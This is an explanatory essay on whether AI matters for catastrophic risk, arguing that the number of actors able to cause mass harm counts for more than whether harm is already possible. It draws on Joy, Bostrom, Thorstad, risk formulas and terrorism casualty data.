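# Why the number of actors able to cause catastrophe matters more than whether catastrophe is already possible

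## What is the argument that catastrophe is already possible?

Writers often respond to warnings about new technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), by saying that catastrophe is already possible. People who worry about AI point out that it could help someone kill on an enormous scale, for instance with an engineered epidemic. The reply is that the means to do this already exist, so AI changes little. In this discussion, a catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10,000 people. Many of the writers involved have in mind something much larger, the collapse of civilisation or the extinction of humanity, which they call existential risk.

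The strongest version of this argument is that anyone who thinks AI makes the world more dangerous has to show that the danger is greater with AI than without it. Nine states already hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, according to Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Since something terrible could have happened without AI, it is not enough to show that something terrible could happen with it. A warning that doesn't meet this standard can do harm if it leads governments to restrict a useful technology while the warheads stay where they are.

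The economist Tyler Cowen made much of the case in a Bloomberg column carried by the Bangkok Post (2023). He wrote that AI "is no more dangerous than the many other existential risks facing humanity", including supervolcanoes, asteroids and nuclear war, which have nothing to do with AI. He also made a separate argument based on what terrorists can already look up. On the possibility that they might use AI to make a bioweapon, he wrote that "thanks to the internet, that is already a major worry".

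People who say that catastrophe is already possible may mean any of three things:

- **Saturation:** nuclear arsenals can already devastate civilisation, so one more way of doing it adds little.
- **Availability:** the dangerous information is already public, so an AI that repeats it adds nothing.
- **Motive:** plenty of people could already kill on a large scale and do not, so ability is not what holds them back.

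Any one of these could be true while the other two are false, and different evidence bears on each.

### Joy's worry about who can act

The opposing idea is older than today's AI. Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took it for granted in his *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* that catastrophe was possible. He called the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century an enormous threat. But nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. He thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would have no such requirements: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He feared "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

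Joy's example was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," Joy wrote. On this view, who can cause a catastrophe, and how many people can, matters more than whether anyone can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed a related worry into his "vulnerable world" hypothesis.

Joy wrote as if the change had almost arrived, but it had not. Dario Amodei quotes Joy's warning with approval in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and is among the most prominent people who hold Joy's view today. Yet he too says that making a biological weapon still takes an enormous amount of expertise, which he fears AI will supply.

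A block of flats can illustrate the terms used in this dispute. Suppose one master key opens every door, and only the caretaker has it. A *route* is a distinct way of causing the harm, so burglary with the master key is one route and breaking a window is another. The caretaker has the *capability* for the first route, which is everything it requires, including the key, the skill to use it unnoticed and access to the building. *Intent* means wanting to steal strongly enough to start working on it. An *attempt* occurs when the caretaker goes ahead, successfully or not. The *able group* is everyone who has the capability for that route at a given time, and for now the caretaker is its only member.

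Now the landlord gives each of 200 tenants a copy of the key. Burglary was already possible, but the number of people able to commit it has grown from one to 201.

Each version of the argument gives a reason not to worry about the new keys. Thieves may already empty the building every week (saturation). A drawing of the key may have hung in the lobby for years, so that anyone who wanted a copy could have cut one (availability). Or caretakers may have come and gone for decades without any of them stealing (motive). In the real dispute, the routes include nuclear war and an engineered epidemic, and the *actors* are the people, groups or states that could decide to attack.

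### Saturation

Saturation means that existing risk is so close to certainty that another source can add little. People tend to raise the idea in passing remarks about nuclear weapons. Michael Vermeer, who studies science and technology policy at RAND, an American research organisation, wrote in Scientific American that "we humans don't need AI's help to destroy ourselves". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun calling doom from AI "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

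Neither LeCun nor Vermeer concludes that AI risk can therefore be ignored. LeCun ranks two dangers without saying how much the smaller one adds to the larger. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, better pandemic surveillance and investment in AI safety research. Cowen comes closer to the full argument, though he apologises to readers who do not find the comparison reassuring. The apology is warranted, because a new danger no worse than nuclear war could still be very bad.

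The fact that existing arsenals can devastate civilisation does not show that a new route to catastrophe would add little to its probability. For that to be true, the existing routes would have to be close to certain to produce a catastrophe within the period that matters. Settling the question therefore requires an estimate of how likely catastrophe already is from all existing routes together, per year and over several decades, which a count of warheads does not provide.

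Severity also matters to anyone concerned about extinction. Vermeer's team asked whether an AI that set out to exterminate humanity could succeed. They judged that detonating every nuclear warhead in the world would most likely leave survivors, but considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. If they are right, a pandemic could do more harm than nuclear weapons already can. At a threshold of 10,000 deaths, this difference doesn't matter, since either could kill many times that number.

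Cowen also claims that AI is more likely to lower total risk than to raise it, because better science would help against the dangers humanity already faces. This can look like the saturation argument, but it is a separate claim. A high level of existing risk strengthens it by leaving more for AI to reduce. But evidence for it would have to come from what AI does for defence, for example in vaccines or disease surveillance, and Cowen concedes in the Bangkok Post column that nobody has a scientific way to measure the net effect.

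### Availability

The most careful work behind the availability version dates from early 2024, when models were far weaker than they are now. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, by their *marginal risk*. This is the risk they add to what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. The framework has six steps: identify the threat and the likely attackers, establish how much risk exists without the models, describe the existing defences, present evidence that the models add risk, assess how easily defenders could respond, and state the uncertainties. They give the example of a model that supplies biological information already on Wikipedia, which only duplicates an existing risk.

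When they applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six, including the one on biosecurity. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot show by itself that risk has gone up.

The framework does not always yield a low estimate. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low at the time for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had made such images possible long before, but the new models made them much easier for people without expertise to produce. So wider access made an already possible harm worse, though the wish to make such images is surely far more common than the wish to kill thousands of strangers.

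The best-known statement of the availability version comes from a RAND study published in the same season, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested models from the summer of 2023 and reported that the troubling outputs "generally mirror information readily available on the internet". They also warned that the technology was changing quickly and that their finding would need monitoring.

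The argument takes two forms. One is that AI only gives attackers information they could have found anyway. The other is that information was never the main obstacle, so even new information would help them little. Kapoor and colleagues raise both in a footnote. The essay *Propaganda or Science*, a defence of open models, illustrates the second with numbers: if lack of knowledge makes up only 0.1% of the difficulty of a bioweapon and other obstacles make up the remaining 99.9%, a language model can remove only that 0.1%. The essay compares this to the atomic bomb, where the hard part is getting refined uranium, not reading the physics.

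Those percentages are parts of a sum, but an attack is more like a series of steps, all of which the attacker has to complete. Let *k* be the chance that a would-be attacker has or can get the necessary knowledge, and *r* the chance that someone with the knowledge manages everything else. The chance of success is then *k* × *r*. If, to use invented figures, AI raises *k* from 0.2 to 0.6 and leaves *r* unchanged, the chance of success triples, however small *r* is. The argument in *Propaganda or Science* therefore works only if *k* is already near 1, meaning that almost everyone who could manage the rest has or can get the knowledge. That may be true for some routes and not for others.

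By 2026 the claim that AI adds nothing to what a search engine gives is mostly reported by people who reject it. Amodei recalls sceptics who said in 2023 that everything necessary was on Google, and answers that this was never true, because certain key steps and much practical know-how were not there. Transformer also treats the claim as an early form of scepticism, and quotes Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, on the difference between asking one question and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". According to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, AI companies told the *New York Times* in April 2026 that their tools do not provide enough information to cause real-world harm. Even if that is so, a tool that does not provide a full recipe can still add to what a search engine gives.

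The claim that knowledge is not the obstacle has lasted better, but it too has critics. Its usual version is that amateurs lack *tacit knowledge*, the hands-on skill people acquire in a laboratory. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by RAND itself, concludes that assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four others at SecureBio, calls lab inexperience a weak security strategy.

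To settle the matter, researchers need to compare people who have AI with similar people who have only older tools, on tasks close to the real ones, and count how many more succeed. Showing that a model can produce dangerous text proves little, and so does finding the same text on a website. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, called for a sound account of how AI could raise the risk and a robust way to test it, and found that existing studies were at an early stage and often speculative. Test results also go out of date quickly, because they apply only to the models available at the time.

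The choice of baseline also matters. A new open-weight model may add almost nothing to what closed models available that month already make possible, but a series of such releases, each harmless by that comparison, could still add up to a large change from the world before any of them.

### Motive

In the motive version of the argument, AI may add to people's capability, but this doesn't matter much because few of them want to carry out an attack. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer that anyone thinking about terrorism should begin by asking "why there is so little of it". His answer was that most people do not want to do it: "They're busy." In the same article, Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, said of trained biologists that "having the skill set doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon." Both still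 think there is some risk, and they argue for closing basic gaps in biosecurity, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

Amodei calls a similar argument "the best objection" and says he has rarely seen anyone raise it. He concedes that even if AI made a biological attack feasible for a disturbed loner, the loner might not want to carry one out. Such an attack could infect the attacker, it is hard to aim at chosen victims, and it takes months of patience. Amodei would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible. He still considers the lack of motive "very flimsy protection to rely on", because motives change and organised terrorists have shown that they will put in the time. His third reason depends on how many people can act, since even an extremely rare motive has to appear only once among millions of people.

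The disagreement is about whether people who gain the capability through AI will behave like the people who have it now. Today's biologists may show restraint because almost nobody wants mass death, in which case a larger group of capable people should show it too. But the restraint may instead reflect who becomes a biologist, after years of study and with a career to lose, and then it may not extend to others. Records of how often capable people have tried to cause mass death would help assess the first explanation. To assess the second, researchers would need to know what people who did want mass death were able to do, and whether difficulty led any of them to choose other weapons or give up.

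Biology doctorates are a poor measure of who could carry out an attack in either case, since an attack also takes money, materials and access, and few graduates may have everything they would need. Batalis told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge or something else stops people.

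## How does total risk depend on the number of people able to act?

Suppose that anyone who holds a master key to the block of flats has a 1% chance of attempting a burglary in a given year, and that half of all attempts succeed. While the caretaker has the only key, the residents can expect one attempt a century and one successful burglary every 200 years. With 201 keys in circulation, they can expect about two attempts and one success a year, even if the new keyholders are no more dishonest or skilled than the caretaker.

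For catastrophes the calculation has to cover several groups, because the states that own nuclear weapons and the people who could start an engineered epidemic differ in number and in how they behave. For each group *i*, let *N*ᵢ be the number of able actors, *r*ᵢ their attempt rate (attempts per able actor per year) and *s*ᵢ the chance that an attempt becomes a catastrophe. Even actors who have everything they need can make mistakes, and the police may catch them, so *s*ᵢ is below 1. Each group contributes *N*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ catastrophes a year on average, and the total yearly rate is the sum over the groups:

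*L* = *N*₁*r*₁*s*₁ + *N*₂*r*₂*s*₂ + *N*₃*r*₃*s*₃ + …

To get from a yearly rate to the risk over a longer period, start with whole periods, as the philosopher Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, does. If the risk in each century is *p*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* centuries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, because humanity has to get through every century in turn. As the periods get shorter and shorter, this rule turns into

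Risk over *T* years = 1 − exp(−*LT*)

where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. When *LT* is small, the risk is nearly *LT* itself: a rate of 0.2% a year gives 3.9% over 20 years, barely less than 20 times 0.2%. When *LT* is large, the risk levels off just below 100%.

The formula assumes that catastrophes occur independently and at a steady rate (a Poisson process). *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) makes the same assumption to count undetected attempts to build a bomb, but notes that decisions about proliferation are not independent. Terrorists' decisions are not independent either, because terrorists copy one another. If attacks cluster, the same average number of attacks means a lower chance of any attack, but more attacks once they begin.

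Researchers already break down risk from AI in much this way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates attempts per actor per year, the chance of success and the damage, first for attackers with little or no AI and then for attackers who use it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and found that more actors, more attempts, more successes and more damage all contributed to the added risk, with no single factor as the main source. The paper advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers.

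In the formula, doubling the number of able actors (*N*), their attempt rate (*r*) or their chance of success (*s*) has the same effect. If *N* matters more in practice, it's because it can grow more. A 10% chance of success can rise tenfold at most, whereas the number of able actors might conceivably grow from dozens to millions. How this growth affects total risk depends on whether *r* and *s* stay the same, and on how much risk there was to begin with.

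### Adding a new source of risk

Suppose AI adds *D* to the yearly rate, so that *L* becomes *L* + *D*. Subtracting the old risk from the new one gives

Added risk = exp(−*LT*) × (1 − exp(−*DT*))

The first factor is the chance that the older dangers would cause no catastrophe during the period. The second is the chance that the new source causes at least one. So the new source changes the outcome only in futures where the older dangers would not have caused a catastrophe.

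Here is what a new source of 0.8% a year does over 20 years, for three levels of existing risk:

| Existing rate (*L*) | Risk without the new source | Risk with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% a year | 3.9% | 18.1% | 14.2 points |
| 3.47% a year | 50.0% | 57.4% | 7.4 points |
| 20% a year | 98.17% | 98.44% | 0.27 points |

Catastrophe was "already possible" in both the top and bottom rows. The bottom row shows saturation, where a catastrophe was already almost certain and the new source raises the risk by about 0.3 percentage points. In the top row, the same source makes a catastrophe more than four times as likely.

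The middle row shows how high existing risk must be for the saturation argument to hold. Even if the world already has a 50% chance of catastrophe over the next 20 years, the new source still has half the effect it would have if there were no existing risk. Existing risk over the period would have to be 90% to cancel 90% of the effect.

Few people who have estimated existing risk put it anywhere near that high. Thorstad collects three estimates. The philosopher Toby Ord put existential risk this century at 16.6%, and the median answer at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks was 19%. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50% chance of collapsing by the century's end. Spread evenly over a hundred years, the first two come to roughly 0.2% a year, as in the top row, and Rees's comes to about 0.7%. Even on Rees's figure, a new source would keep 87% of its effect over 20 years.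 These estimates are informed guesses, and they concern events far worse than 10,000 deaths, so the rate for catastrophes at that lower threshold must be higher. But for the collapse of civilisation, the saturation argument requires a risk many times greater than any of the three.

The length of the period matters too, because any constant risk becomes a near-certainty over a long enough time. Thorstad's argument about background risk depends on this. He reworks a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of what it would cost, per year of human life saved, to cut the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1%. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years, and one of their models gave a cost of $18 to $50. When Thorstad includes other extinction risks totalling 1% a century, the cost stays about the same. At 20% a century it rises to between $7,100 and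 $20,000, because something else would have ended humanity before most of the future generations in the estimate were born. A risk of 20% a century makes extinction almost certain over a million years, but amounts to about 4% over 20 years.

Thorstad is writing about extinction, which can happen only once, but events that kill 10,000 people can recur, so the chance of "at least one" is a misleading measure for them. In every row of the table, the new source adds the same number of catastrophes on average, *D* × *T*, or 0.16 over 20 years. If ordinary wars count, an event with 10,000 deaths is already almost certain in the next 20 years, yet nobody concludes that one more war would hardly matter. Even where saturation is real, it is little reassurance at this threshold, because a second catastrophe would kill more people.

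*D* may also be larger than a study of any one weapon would suggest. A single technology can enlarge the groups able to cause catastrophe by several routes at once, and *D* is the sum of what it adds to each. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) maps ways smaller conflicts could contribute to AI risk, and several of them involve the spread of AI capabilities to non-state actors.

### From ten able actors to a million

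Suppose a motive is so rare that each person able to cause a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting it in any given year. Ten such people would make one attempt every 100,000 years on average, and no government would plan for it. A million of them would make about one attempt a year. If one attempt in 125 became a catastrophe, this motive would add a risk of about 0.8% a year.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) illustrates this difference with a thought experiment in which physicists in the 1930s find a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb requires fissile material that is very hard to produce. If these "easy nukes" had been possible, Bostrom thinks, any inventive science student could soon have worked out how to make them, and no ban on physics could have kept the secret for long. In what he calls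 the optimistic version, nihilists, extortionists and people curious to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities, people would have fled the rest, and governments would have searched homes for batteries and glass.

Bostrom calls such a situation a *Type-1 vulnerability*, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that a small minority makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. This minority is the *apocalyptic residual*, the actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, a threshold far above 10,000 deaths. The definition also assumes what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, in which states can't reliably stop individuals from acting, no world body can reliably solve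 global problems, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now.

He contrasts this with a nuclear first strike. If only one in a million of the actors able to launch one would choose to, he writes, a handful of actors having that ability would not be very alarming. He worries that states may have ordinary, widely shared reasons to strike, which is a separate problem from how many actors are able to.

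How easy an attack is and how much harm it does can offset each other. In Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. He thinks this might not count as a Type-1 vulnerability, since most cities would probably escape destruction. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a similar team also needs a year, but a single release of the biological agent it makes can kill billions, and Bostrom expects civilisation to fall within a few years. *N*, *r* and *s* could be identical in the two cases, but bringing down civilisation would take hundreds of successful nuclear attacks and only one successful biological attack.

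In an example with invented figures, some team succeeds once every two years on average. The chance of at least one success in five years is then 92%, and this is the chance of bio-doom, since one success is enough. Ten successes would be far too few to devastate civilisation with small nuclear bombs, and the chance of even that many in five years is less than one in 3,000. At the threshold of 10,000 deaths the contrast mostly disappears, because one small nuclear bomb in a crowded city could kill more people than that.

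Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. By contrast, in the top row of the table, where rates are low, halving the number of willing attackers would nearly halve the risk they contribute. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so devastating civilisation might take thousands of willing users or just one. Bostrom treats each power of ten in the number of users needed as about equally likely. Halving a group reduces it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the uncertainty covers three to six powers of ten, halving the residual prevents devastation in only 5% to 10% of cases. In the other cases, either enough willing people remain or there were too few to begin with.

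By the same reasoning, modest reductions in the number of people able to act, such as halving it, seem nearly useless against the most destructive technologies imaginable but well worth making against a source of risk that produces an attempt once every few decades.

*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) contrasts Bostrom's view with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and world government stay as weak as they are. Nielsen, a physicist, used to assume this but now has doubts. He also points out that the destructiveness of a technology depends on what surrounds it. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade. Defences of this kind lower *s* for every member of the able group, however large it has become.

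### Whether large numbers guarantee an attack

Bostrom writes that the ruin of hundreds of cities in his thought experiment "almost follows from the law of large numbers". Under that law, the average result of enough independent trials settles near its expected value. He combines it with an assumption he finds plausible, that any randomly chosen person has some small but appreciable chance of wanting to cause such destruction. Elsewhere he suggests that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be more than 8,000 people worldwide.

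The result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose nobody knows the attempt rate for some route. There is a 10% chance that it is one in a million per person per year, and a 90% chance that it is zero, perhaps because the act repels even people who are willing to kill. The average rate, weighted by these chances, is one in ten million. If ten million people are able to act, that makes one expected attempt a year, and the formula then gives a 63% chance of at least one attempt within the year.

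The chance of at least one attempt in the year is about 10%, because that is the chance that the yearly rate of attempts per able person is one in a million rather than zero. If it is one in a million, we should expect about ten attempts from ten million able people, and at least one is almost certain. If it is zero, there will never be an attempt, even with another billion able people. Treating the ten million people as independent chances gives the wrong answer because they all share one unknown rate.

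Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, found the same error in a much older argument from large numbers. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that a galaxy with so many stars shows no sign of other civilisations. In their simplified example, nine unknown factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at each star, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is set at its midpoint, 0.1, that chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have 100 civilisations on average. The chance of an empty galaxy would then be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. When they let each factor vary over its whole range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. The average was still 100 because a minority of galaxies had very large numbers of civilisations.

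How much this weakens Bostrom's case depends on how plausible a rate of zero is. It isn't very plausible for blowing up a city, given what people have done with the weapons they had. It is harder to judge for an uncontrollable epidemic that would also reach the attacker's own family. Rather than assuming the rate is either one in a million or zero, it is more realistic to assume it could lie anywhere across several powers of ten. If the uncertainty is spread evenly over six powers of ten, then through most of that range each tenfold growth in the able group adds about 17 percentage points to the chance of an attempt within the year. The number of able people still matters a great deal, but the risk grows less than proportionally with it.

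A measured attempt rate is also less informative when fewer people were able to act. In the earlier example, the rate was either one in a million or zero, with a 10% chance of the higher rate. If 10,000 people had been able to act for 20 years without a single attempt, that chance should fall only to 8.3%, because even at one in a million such a small group would most likely have made no attempts. One year without an attempt among ten million able people would almost rule out the higher rate. A long period without attempts among a few experts is therefore weak evidence about what millions would do.

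The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the number of people able to kill on a large scale has been growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a November 2018 blog post replying to Bostrom, he wrote that people keep warning that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or computers, but that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend. He quoted Sandberg, who had looked for one in the lethality of weapons and found no strong trend in the damage small actors do. The post doesn't cover the effects of AI since then, but it rightly puts the burden of proof on those who claim that *N* is growing, and they need to show this separately for each route to catastrophe.

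John Sotos took the argument from numbers furthest, in a 2019 model of how long technological civilisations last. The model has two parameters, one for a civilisation's biotechnology and one for its psychology and society, and the civilisation lasts less than 1 divided by their product. Average waits are calculated from yearly rates in the same way, so an event with a rate of 2% a year takes 50 years to happen on average. Sotos estimated the biotechnology parameter from research papers in the PubMed database. Even with optimistic values for the other parameter, the model gave humanity a median survival time of decades to centuries.

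Sotos also calculated that after 80 times the median survival time, only one civilisation in 10²⁴ would be left. That figure comes from halving the number of survivors 80 times, which assumes that the danger never falls, however many near misses a civilisation has had and whatever defences it has built. The psychological parameter is also a problem, because it serves as the attempt rate, and the dispute over motive is about how large that rate is. The short lifetimes do follow if many people are able to act, the rate of attempts is steady and civilisations do not learn, but they are not evidence that humanity is in that position.

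Sotos offered his model as an answer to the Fermi paradox, proposing that we see no sign of other civilisations because they destroy themselves with biotechnology. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) had already proposed that in every civilisation that reaches the space age, some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. Sandberg and his co-authors have a good objection to such explanations, which must hold almost without exception, since a galaxy in which 99% of civilisations killed themselves could still contain many others. The explanations also rest on strong claims about what aliens want. If an empty galaxy is unsurprising anyway, the lack of visible aliens is not evidence about what happens when more people can cause a catastrophe.

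### Ability and motive in the same person

Up to this point every able actor in a group has had the same attempt rate. Real people differ, and an attack needs ability and motive in the same person, or at least in the same small team. Take a population of *M* people. Let each person's ability be 1 if they have the capability and 0 if they don't, and let their motive be the yearly rate at which they would make attempts if they were able. Multiplying the two for each person and adding up the results gives

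Attempts per year = *M* × (mean ability × mean motive + covariance of ability and motive)

The covariance between motivation and ability is positive if motivated people are more likely than others to be able to cause a catastrophe, negative if they are less likely, and zero if they are equally likely.

Suppose that 10,000 people in a population of a million are able to cause a catastrophe. A thousand of the million are motivated, meaning that each would make an attempt about once a century if able, and the rest never would. If ability is independent of motive, ten of the motivated people are able, and together they make about one attempt a decade. If motivated people instead rarely complete the long training required, so that only one of them is able, there is about one attempt a century. In this second case, the covariance between ability and motive is negative.

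A new technology now makes 100,000 people able to act, whatever their motives. They include 100 of the thousand motivated people, who together make one attempt a year. The number of able people has grown tenfold, but the number of attempts has grown a hundredfold, because the technology has also removed whatever kept motivated people out of the able group. If it had reached only people much like those who were already able, the number of attempts would have grown tenfold, to one a decade. If none of the newcomers had been motivated, it would not have grown.

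Counting the people AI makes able to cause a catastrophe is therefore not enough to predict the number of attempts. If the people who want mass death are less able than others to cause it (a negative covariance between intent and ability), risk today is lower than if the two were unrelated, but it could also rise more if the barrier holding those people back falls. Evidence on terrorists is needed to tell whether they are in fact less able.

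Risk analysts debated the same omission long before AI drew attention to it. Several American methods for protecting infrastructure from terrorists used the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) objected that the formula ignores correlations among the three terms. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) added that ignoring these correlations can reverse a ranking, giving the safer target the higher score. They also warned that if intelligent attackers learn where defenders expect an attack, they can strike somewhere else, making the defenders' estimate worse than a random guess.

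That criticism is a reason to doubt any precise value for *r*, including the illustrative ones used here. The covariance formula still holds, since it applies to any population. But attackers who adapt will change their attempt rates and chances of success as the defences change, and a model that holds both fixed while *N* grows leaves this out.

### The unilateralist's curse

The number of people able to act can matter even when nobody means any harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, and all of them care only about the common good. Its examples include a scientist who reveals a dangerous discovery against the judgement of his colleagues, and one of twenty technologically advanced nations that decides alone to cool the planet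 by spraying particles into the atmosphere. In a historical case, the landowner Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many people could have introduced rabbits, and it took only one person who thought a few would do little harm.

In the model, each of *N* agents estimates the value of the step and acts if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors. If the step is in fact harmful and each agent has a chance *p* of mistakenly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one agent goes ahead is

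1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent acts mistakenly 16% of the time. The chance that somebody acts rises to about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty, as in the example of the nations. Even if the group's average judgement is excellent, the most optimistic member determines whether anyone acts.

This is the same as the one-in-a-million calculation, but with honest error in place of malice. Such errors are far more common than a wish for mass death, so a few agents are enough to create a serious risk. The calculation also has the same weakness, because it assumes that the errors are independent. If all twenty nations rely on the same flawed climate model, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and adding more nations will raise the risk less than the formula predicts.

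Agents who understand the problem can protect themselves to some extent. Each can consider what it would mean to be the only one in favour, and require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. In one version of the model, the best threshold rises from zero for a single agent to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people wrongly treat the curse as inherent to agents. Bostrom and his co-authors had already accepted that fully rational agents could escape it, but they doubt that real people can do the reasoning. They suggest simpler rules, such as voting and respecting the result. They also admit that many advances came from mavericks who would have lost the vote, which is awkward for their proposal.

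Such remedies work best when the group is small and its members know one another. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists splice together genes from different organisms. The pause held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar settled on guidelines. A million people who could each take the same step would find it much harder to hold a vote, or even to identify one another.

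## How often do people with the means attempt mass killing?

So far the attempt rate *r* has been an invented number. Estimating it requires knowing how many attempts people have made and how many people were able to make one. Terrorism databases record attacks that took place fairly well but abandoned plans poorly, and hardly anyone has counted the people who could have attacked but didn't.

### How many people terrorist attacks kill

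The Global Terrorism Database, compiled at the University of Maryland, lists attacks by non-state actors with political or ideological motives. Tin, Hertelendy and colleagues (2021), in *50 Years of Mass-Fatality Terrorist Attacks*, searched it for the years 1970 to 2019 and sorted 168,003 attacks by the number of people killed:

| Deaths | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85,225 | 50.73% |
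| 1 to 10 | 67,356 | 40.10% |
| 11 to 50 | 5,791 | 3.45% |
| 51 to 100 | 405 | 0.24% |
| Over 100 | 149 | 0.09% |
| Unknown | 9,077 | 5.40% |

Half the attacks killed nobody, and fewer than one in a thousand killed more than 100 people. Only a handful of attacks have killed more than 1,000, or at most a few in every 100,000. They include the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, and the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, which killed over 1,100. No terrorist attack has killed close to 10,000 people.

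These shares depend on what the database's compilers count as terrorism. According to Our World in Data's *Terrorism deaths*, the database includes sabotage and even arson against 5G phone masts, so a death toll of zero often means the attackers were not trying to kill. The share of "mass-casualty" attacks also depends on the threshold researchers choose, according to *Preliminary Examination of the Prevalence and Correlates of Mass Casualty Terrorist Attacks*. In the table, 3.8% of attacks killed more than 10 people, about 40 times the share that killed more than 100.

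Our World in Data's copy of the database stops in 2021. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) covers later years, using records kept by the risk-intelligence company Dragonfly. It reports 2,944 attacks and 5,582 deaths in 2025. One attack that year killed more than 100 people, compared with five in 2024. HSToday's *Lone-Actor Terrorism* cites a third database, which lists 7,000 to 10,000 attacks a year. Compilers can disagree this much about small incidents, but an attack that kills hundreds is hard to overlook, so counts of the largest attacks are probably more reliable than the totals.

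### The heavy tail

A small fraction of terrorist attacks causes a large part of the deaths. According to *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks*, the deadliest 1% of attacks in the Global Terrorism Database accounted for 69,156 of 219,078 deaths, or 32%.

The sizes of terrorist attacks have a *heavy-tailed* distribution, which means the largest can be several times bigger than any before it. Human height does not, since nobody is twice as tall as the next tallest person. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. Among attacks that killed at least ten people, the frequency of attacks with *x* deaths fell roughly in proportion to *x*⁻²·⁴, a power law. The chance that an attack kills *at least* *x* people then falls as *x*⁻¹·⁴,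 so attacks ten times as deadly are about 25 times as rare. Under a bell curve, an attack ten times larger than usual would practically never happen.

Clauset and Woodard wanted to know whether 11 September was a freak event. They removed the New York attacks, which killed 2,749 people, from the data, leaving a 2007 truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500, as the largest attack. They then drew thousands of random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to each sample, and used each curve to calculate the chance of at least one attack as large as New York's in 40 years. With a power law, the chance was about 30%, or 35% when they also let the data determine where the tail begins. With two other curves that fit about equally well, it was 19% and 11%. Using only data from before September 2001 gave a similar result. An analyst in 2000 who assumed that attacks could not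 get much worse than the worst so far would have been badly wrong, and the data available at the time already gave reason to doubt that assumption.

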